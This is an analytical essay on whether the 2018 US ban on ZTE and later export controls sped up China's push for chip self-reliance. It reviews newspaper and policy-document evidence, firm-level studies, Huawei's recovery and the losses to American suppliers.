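The newspaper coverage might have been only rhetoric, since state newspapers print what the state wants people to hear. Tan and colleagues therefore also counted documents from the Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the State Council, looking for the terms "chokepoint" and "whole-of-nation system", which refers to the state's coordination of companies, laboratories and universities behind one technological goal. The number of these documents also rose from 2018.

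The policy documents add something because officials have to act on them. In 2019 the State Council encouraged companies and universities in special zones to work together on chokepoint products, and in 2021 the legislature called for public money for the same purpose. One document also gives Allen some of the support that the newspaper series cannot. On 16 May 2018, a month after the ban, the Party group in the science ministry issued guidance on "sorting out key areas of 'chokepoint' technologies". That was almost a year before the science foundation asked for proposals. (Oddly, it is a ministry document, a type that Tan and colleagues say they left out of their count.)

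A count of documents still gives each one equal weight. A State Council paper of December 2018 on farm machinery that mentions "chokepoint" counts as much as a budget, although a budget deserves more weight. The choice of terms is also a problem. A research assistant picked them while reading the People's Daily, and they omit "controlled by others", the phrase China's 2016 innovation strategy used for much the same fear. Some of the jump may therefore reflect a new slogan replacing an old one. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a change of slogan would not explain why talk of international cooperation declined at the same time.

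### What else happened in 2018

Tan and colleagues describe a pattern and match it to events, but they do not estimate what would have happened without the ban. Farrell acknowledges this in *Why China is going it alone on technology*, a post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. "This is correlation, not causation," he writes, adding that nobody can observe a world in which Washington left ZTE and Huawei alone.

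The most obvious rival cause is the tariff dispute, which began in the same weeks. An analyst interviewed by The Diplomat (2018) called the tariffs of March a "quantitative escalation" and the events of April a "qualitative" one. Monthly figures can hardly separate the effects of the tariffs from those of the ban, but the wording of articles helps to some extent. Tariffs make it harder for China to sell, while chokepoints make it harder for China to buy, and articles from April 2018 that warned of being "choked" cited the ZTE order by name. The term "self-reliance" is more ambiguous, since tariffs could prompt calls for it just as easily.

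Other American measures directly affected technology. The Trump administration had already blocked the sale of an American chipmaker, Lattice Semiconductor, to a group with Chinese backing (Segal, China Leadership Monitor, 2019). Later in 2018, Congress passed a law providing for new controls on "emerging and foundational technologies".

American actions against Huawei make it difficult to say how long the effect of the ZTE ban lasted. When a committee of China's legislature warned of a foreign "stranglehold" in December 2018, Caixin Global's *China's 'Weak' Research Can't Break Foreign Technology 'Stranglehold,' Legislators Warn* (2018) linked the warning to both ZTE and Meng's arrest. The decoupling theme spiked again in May 2019, when Huawei went on the Entity List. Tan and colleagues treat the second shock as a series of American actions that began with ZTE. As evidence that the controls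 came as a surprise, they cite the export control law and several counter-sanctions measures that China passed in 2020 and 2021, some of which were proposed two weeks after Huawei's listing. But if Beijing had already learned from ZTE what to expect, it is odd that these proposals did not come until a year later. The first rise, in April 2018, can plausibly be attributed to the ban, but changes after December must be attributed to both ZTE and Huawei.

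By the end of the period, the vocabulary may also have come from research on weaponized interdependence. In early 2021 Xu Xiujun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, restated Farrell and Newman's theory in a Chinese security journal, with SWIFT as the example, and urged China to build central nodes of its own. ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* translated the essay. Some Chinese analysts were now describing their country's weakness in terms they had learned from two of the people measuring it. Farrell and Newman's article cannot have affected the rise of April 2018, because it was published a year later.

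The study is weakest on Xi. Tan and colleagues reject the idea that his leadership explains the change, but their test covers only 2012 and 2013. They show that newspapers did not change their language when he took power at the end of 2012, and that he began to speak of network security only in August 2013, after Snowden's revelations. This is good evidence against the view that Xi caused the first shift, but it has no bearing on the second, because his position had changed by 2018. A week before the ban, the USCC (2018), a US congressional commission on China, reported that the Party had tightened its grip at the legislature's session in March, which also approved a reshuffle of the government. A more disciplined government might well produce newspapers that repeat the same phrases and policies that come from the centre, which are the two things that Tan and colleagues measured. Party discipline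 would not explain, however, why the newspapers' common message in April was about being choked.

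## Whether the pressure sped up China's own chip industry

Chokepoints got more attention in Chinese newspapers and policy documents after April 2018, which is a sign of greater effort. Whether Chinese companies then learned to make better chips and whether American companies lost sales are separate questions. If Huawei replaces an American part with a Japanese one, an American company loses a sale but China is no more capable than before. A Chinese chipmaker can also double its research budget and still be unable to make a good processor. People who argue over whether export controls "backfire" often treat evidence of one of these three effects as evidence of another.

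### How a cut-off can help Chinese suppliers, and what holds them back

A ban can speed up indigenous substitution, the replacement of imported technology with domestic equivalents. A new chip supplier needs customers because its products improve as engineers fix the faults that users find. Few companies want to find those faults themselves, so many Chinese companies preferred foreign parts. When a ban cuts off those parts, the companies have less choice. Domestic suppliers then get orders and practice, and the state has a stronger reason to cover their losses.

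Fear of a ban can have the same effect. In 2019 more than 800 people at Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese chipmaker, and its suppliers worked full-time on removing American technology. The company also took on several Chinese equipment makers as partners. Gregory Allen, who recounts this in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, notes that no significant American controls applied to the company at the time.

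Chinese chipmakers needed foreign technology and training as well as willing customers. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* lists what Chinese firms had to get from the United States and its allies to produce advanced chips: manufacturing equipment, advanced materials, design software and licences to use existing designs. According to Allen, before October 2022 foreign equipment makers trained Chinese chipmakers to get the most out of their machines and sometimes did contract research for them on advanced production processes.

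The ZTE ban took chips away from one company, which gave China a reason to make its own, but it left Chinese chipmakers free to buy American machines. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, recommended withholding the equipment instead. They argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. If those countries refused, China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could then deny them to particular users.

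Khan and Flynn's argument depends on who makes chipmaking equipment, not on the ZTE case. The case slightly complicates their plan, because Washington denied chips to a particular user, ZTE, and that denial alarmed Beijing about depending on foreign chips at all. Their plan would work only if the equipment controls were tight enough to withstand the effort to make chips domestically that such denials provoke.

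### Lewis's warning

Within about a week of the ban, James Lewis, then a senior vice president at the think tank CSIS, predicted the backlash in *ZTE and Building America's Competitors*. He agreed that ZTE deserved punishment, but expected foreign suppliers to move quickly to replace American ones and Beijing to become keener on Chinese suppliers. He also expected other companies to start making parts they had never made before, and American firms to lose market share permanently. He would have preferred large additional fines that did not cut off ZTE's supplies.

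Lewis's main precedent was satellites. In the 1990s the Clinton administration classed commercial satellites and their components as munitions, so a satellite worth millions of dollars needed an American export licence if it contained a single $12 American part. European companies began looking for other suppliers almost immediately, and within a few years they were advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms export regulations. China's space programme continued despite the controls.

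The precedent is good evidence that American companies can lose sales, but weaker evidence about Chinese capability, because the companies that replaced the American parts were European and could already draw on advanced industries. Replacing those parts also took years, whereas the ZTE ban lasted 88 days, during which no foreign supplier restarted ZTE's production.

Trump then ended the ban on terms similar to those Lewis had wanted, with a very large penalty and continued access to American parts. The settlement also kept a new ban in reserve, which Lewis had not suggested. The seven-year cut-off he warned about never happened, so we cannot tell from the ZTE case whether he was right about its effects on suppliers. Later evidence supports his more modest claim that the ban would strengthen Beijing's desire to replace American technology.

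### Was the cost already paid?

Allen accepts much of this. In his 2023 report for CSIS, he writes that a country which exploits its position in the chip industry risks driving its customers to reduce their dependence on it, so it has to weigh the immediate gain against the leverage it may lose later. But he thinks most of that harm was already being done before President Joe Biden took office, because China had been committed to self-sufficiency at least since the ZTE ban. A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's efforts to get rid of American and allied technology were "already an eleven" before the October 7 controls. If China was going to do everything it could anyway, Washington would gain nothing from restraint, and its remaining task was to make the Chinese effort fail.

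Lewis and Allen disagree less than they seem to, because Allen is defending the 2022 controls, not the ZTE ban. If anything, his argument counts against the ban, since on his account much of the push for China to build its own chip industry came in 2018, when Washington got only a settlement with one company in return.

The "eleven" claim is weak because an American official had an obvious reason to say that the policy had no added downside, and because the effort never depended on Beijing alone. In the equipment report, Allen asks the reader to imagine that the United States offered to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own submarine builders, so the sales would not preserve America's lead. That is surely right about submarines, which only the navy buys, but chips have thousands of customers, many of whom would happily buy American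 parts if they could count on getting them. Beijing's determination may have been at its limit by 2022 while Chinese companies could still become more willing to put up with domestic chips.

There is some evidence that the pressure sped up China's chip industry. Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the American controls. *Backfire*, ITIF's 2025 study of Huawei, reports that when Washington banned the H20 too that year, Huawei's competing Ascend 910C gained in the Chinese market almost immediately.

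### What Chinese equipment makers achieved

Allen has stronger evidence on the machines that make chips. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought. Bernstein, an equity research firm, puts the share in China at 15 percent. Almost all of this equipment was for older generations of chips. Beijing's 2015 roadmap had aimed for 30 percent of the equipment used in 20 to 14 nanometre production, a fairly advanced class, to be Chinese by 2025.

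China made better progress elsewhere. Bernstein judged in September 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the severity of American controls does. He points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, with no American controls on that equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, also without a ban. China can evidently replace foreign suppliers without being provoked, so American pressure did not cause every Chinese success since 2018.

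Research spending followed a similar pattern. Allen found that spending by the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers grew extremely fast after 2015, both before and after the controls began, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased China's desire for domestic equipment while leaving its companies free to hire American experts and buy American components. The 2022 controls then took much of that help away. Alternatively, he writes, Chinese chipmakers may have stockpiled so many foreign machines that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. He admits that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

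The data also leave out Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment and Huawei's own equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish such figures. Huawei had more reason than almost anyone to replace American technology, so the omission may hide the strongest response. Stockpiling also makes market share a poor measure of progress. If Chinese chipmakers rush to buy foreign machines before the next ban, Chinese equipment makers' share of the market can fall even as their sales rise.

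### Huawei's recovery

ITIF makes the strongest claim of a backfire, arguing that Huawei is more innovative than before Washington tried to choke its supply chain. Huawei's share of the world market for telecommunications equipment rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. The company says that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. HarmonyOS, the operating system it developed in case it lost Android, runs on more than a billion devices.

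Huawei kept its position in network equipment, but by ITIF's own figures it lost most of its position in phones, where customers notice an outdated chip. Its share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4 percent by December 2024. Its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, went from 16 percent of the smartphone chip market in mid-2020 to zero two years later, and was back to 4 percent in early 2025.

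Huawei's long preparation also weakens the claim that the restrictions caused its innovations. ITIF dates the preparation to 2012, so Huawei did not start work on substitutes in response to the 2019 ban or the one on ZTE, although the bans may well have made it work faster.

Some of the gain in capability was real. *Recovering from geopolitical risk*, by Tse, Dong and colleagues, recounts how Huawei lost access to Taiwanese factories in 2020 and turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which became its supplier of 7-nanometre chips. An American rule had in effect given SMIC one of the best customers in the country. But ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) still put China about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors and similar chips.

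### Comparing restricted companies with others

Because one company's history cannot show what it would have done without the restrictions, several groups of economists have compared restricted Chinese companies with similar unrestricted ones. None of these studies isolates the effect of the ZTE ban, and their findings conflict.

The best evidence that controls stimulate research comes from a 2007 rule that restricted US exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. Officials had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from the whole world, so other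 foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Over the following years, the affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to the comparison group.

Liu and colleagues also found that the affected firms' Chinese suppliers increased their patent applications for related technologies by 361 percent. The increase is small in absolute terms, at about 0.07 extra applications per supplier each year, from a base of roughly 0.02. They identified the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of these firms may have become suppliers because of it. The result for research spending is less certain than the one for patents because it loses statistical significance when they match firms more closely.

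In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. They identified 182 Chinese firms on the list in a patent database and compared those added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Being added to the list reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. By some measures, firms without such partners patented more.

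*Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also matched listed firms with unlisted ones, but found that the controls stimulated innovation. The World Bank result and the one for 2007 may differ partly because the restrictions took away different things. The 2007 rule removed particular products, which gave firms a specific gap to fill. An Entity List entry can also end a firm's research partnerships, which are harder to replace than components. This does not explain the results of Anwar and colleagues, who studied the same list as the World Bank team.

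Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed Chinese companies and a group of similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency. They conclude that the list shrinks companies without, on average, driving them out of business. The finding about survival needs some caution, because the sample included only listed companies with at least three years of data after listing and so would have missed any that collapsed quickly. The losses may also be overstated if some companies moved business into new affiliates, which the data do not capture.

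Patents are an imperfect measure of capability because a company can file more of them without making a better chip. The studies provide fair evidence that losing foreign inputs pushes some Chinese firms to do more research, but much less evidence that the research closed the gap with foreign chipmakers.

### What American companies lost

The immediate losses to American suppliers are better established. Investors marked down the shares of ZTE's direct American suppliers by 3.33 percent after the 2018 ban, according to *Stock market reaction to global supply chain disruptions*. Jeffrey Allen (2021), who is not the CSIS author, found that risk-adjusted returns fell by 2.2 percentage points for American suppliers of sanctioned Chinese technology companies.

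The most detailed study, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It compared American companies whose Chinese customers had been put on US control lists with similarly sized American exporters to China in the same industry. Shares in the 156 affected suppliers it examined between 2010 and 2022 fell by an abnormal 2.5 percent, or about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. The suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list, and over the next three years they did not find enough new customers elsewhere to replace those they had lost.

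The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not in sales, and it may not have lasted. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later study of American mutual funds, finds that the share prices of affected suppliers recovered. ITIF estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei alone between 2021 and 2024.

Chinese companies gained much of what the Americans lost. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms added new Chinese suppliers while their total number of suppliers stayed about the same. Foreign suppliers outside the United States also earned more after their Chinese customers were listed. These results are close to what Lewis had predicted. They show that the buyers found other suppliers, but not that the new parts were as good as the old ones.

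By contrast, Allen found that the three largest American equipment companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, probably because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling. But the United States lost production as American firms moved manufacturing to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, partly to avoid controls that covered only goods leaving the United States. In 2016 these companies' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States, and by 2024 they were 3.1 times.

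In the long run, lost sales could leave less money for research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models this effect and concludes that losing the Chinese market would slow American innovation. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* expects equipment makers to recover in the longer term because the world will still need chips and someone will build the factories outside China.

CSIS has published work on both sides. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch warned in October 2024 that Chinese companies were designing American parts out of their products, which makes controls less effective and cuts the revenue that pays for American research. In another 2024 CSIS report, Schumacher looked at thirty firms and found no harm to innovation. The warning may yet come true, but so far there is much stronger evidence that American companies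 lost sales than that they fell behind as a result.

### ZTE and Huawei by late 2026

Little of this research examines which American parts ZTE itself replaced, and none of it shows how far ZTE's reliance on them fell after the ban. Neither side seems to have expected ZTE to stop using American parts entirely, since the June 2018 settlement included disclosure rules for the American-controlled parts it would go on using. For ten years ZTE faced the threat of a new ban, which gave it a strong reason to look for substitutes, but unlike Huawei it could keep buying American chips while it looked.

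Huawei is therefore the usual measure of how far Chinese chips have come, and the latest evidence is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

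Yet Chinese AI companies are putting Huawei's chips to serious use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model for paying users tests the chips under real conditions and gives Huawei the kind of practice a new supplier needs.

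Neither comparison includes a China that was never under pressure, so we can't treat Horinger as proof that the pressure worked or DeepSeek as proof that it backfired. Without the restrictions, Huawei might have had far more computing capacity, because Taiwanese factories could have kept making its chips. DeepSeek might have had little use for Huawei's chips, because it could have bought Nvidia's best ones. The restrictions could therefore have reduced the supply of Chinese chips while increasing demand for them.

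Even a reliable estimate of that combined effect would be weak evidence about the effect of the ZTE ban. The period between the ban and these reports also included Huawei's listing, the rule that cut it off from Taiwanese factories, the October 7 controls, years of Chinese subsidies and a worldwide rush to build AI data centres. Each of these probably affected Huawei's chip production more directly than the ban, which cut off a rival company from American parts for 88 days.
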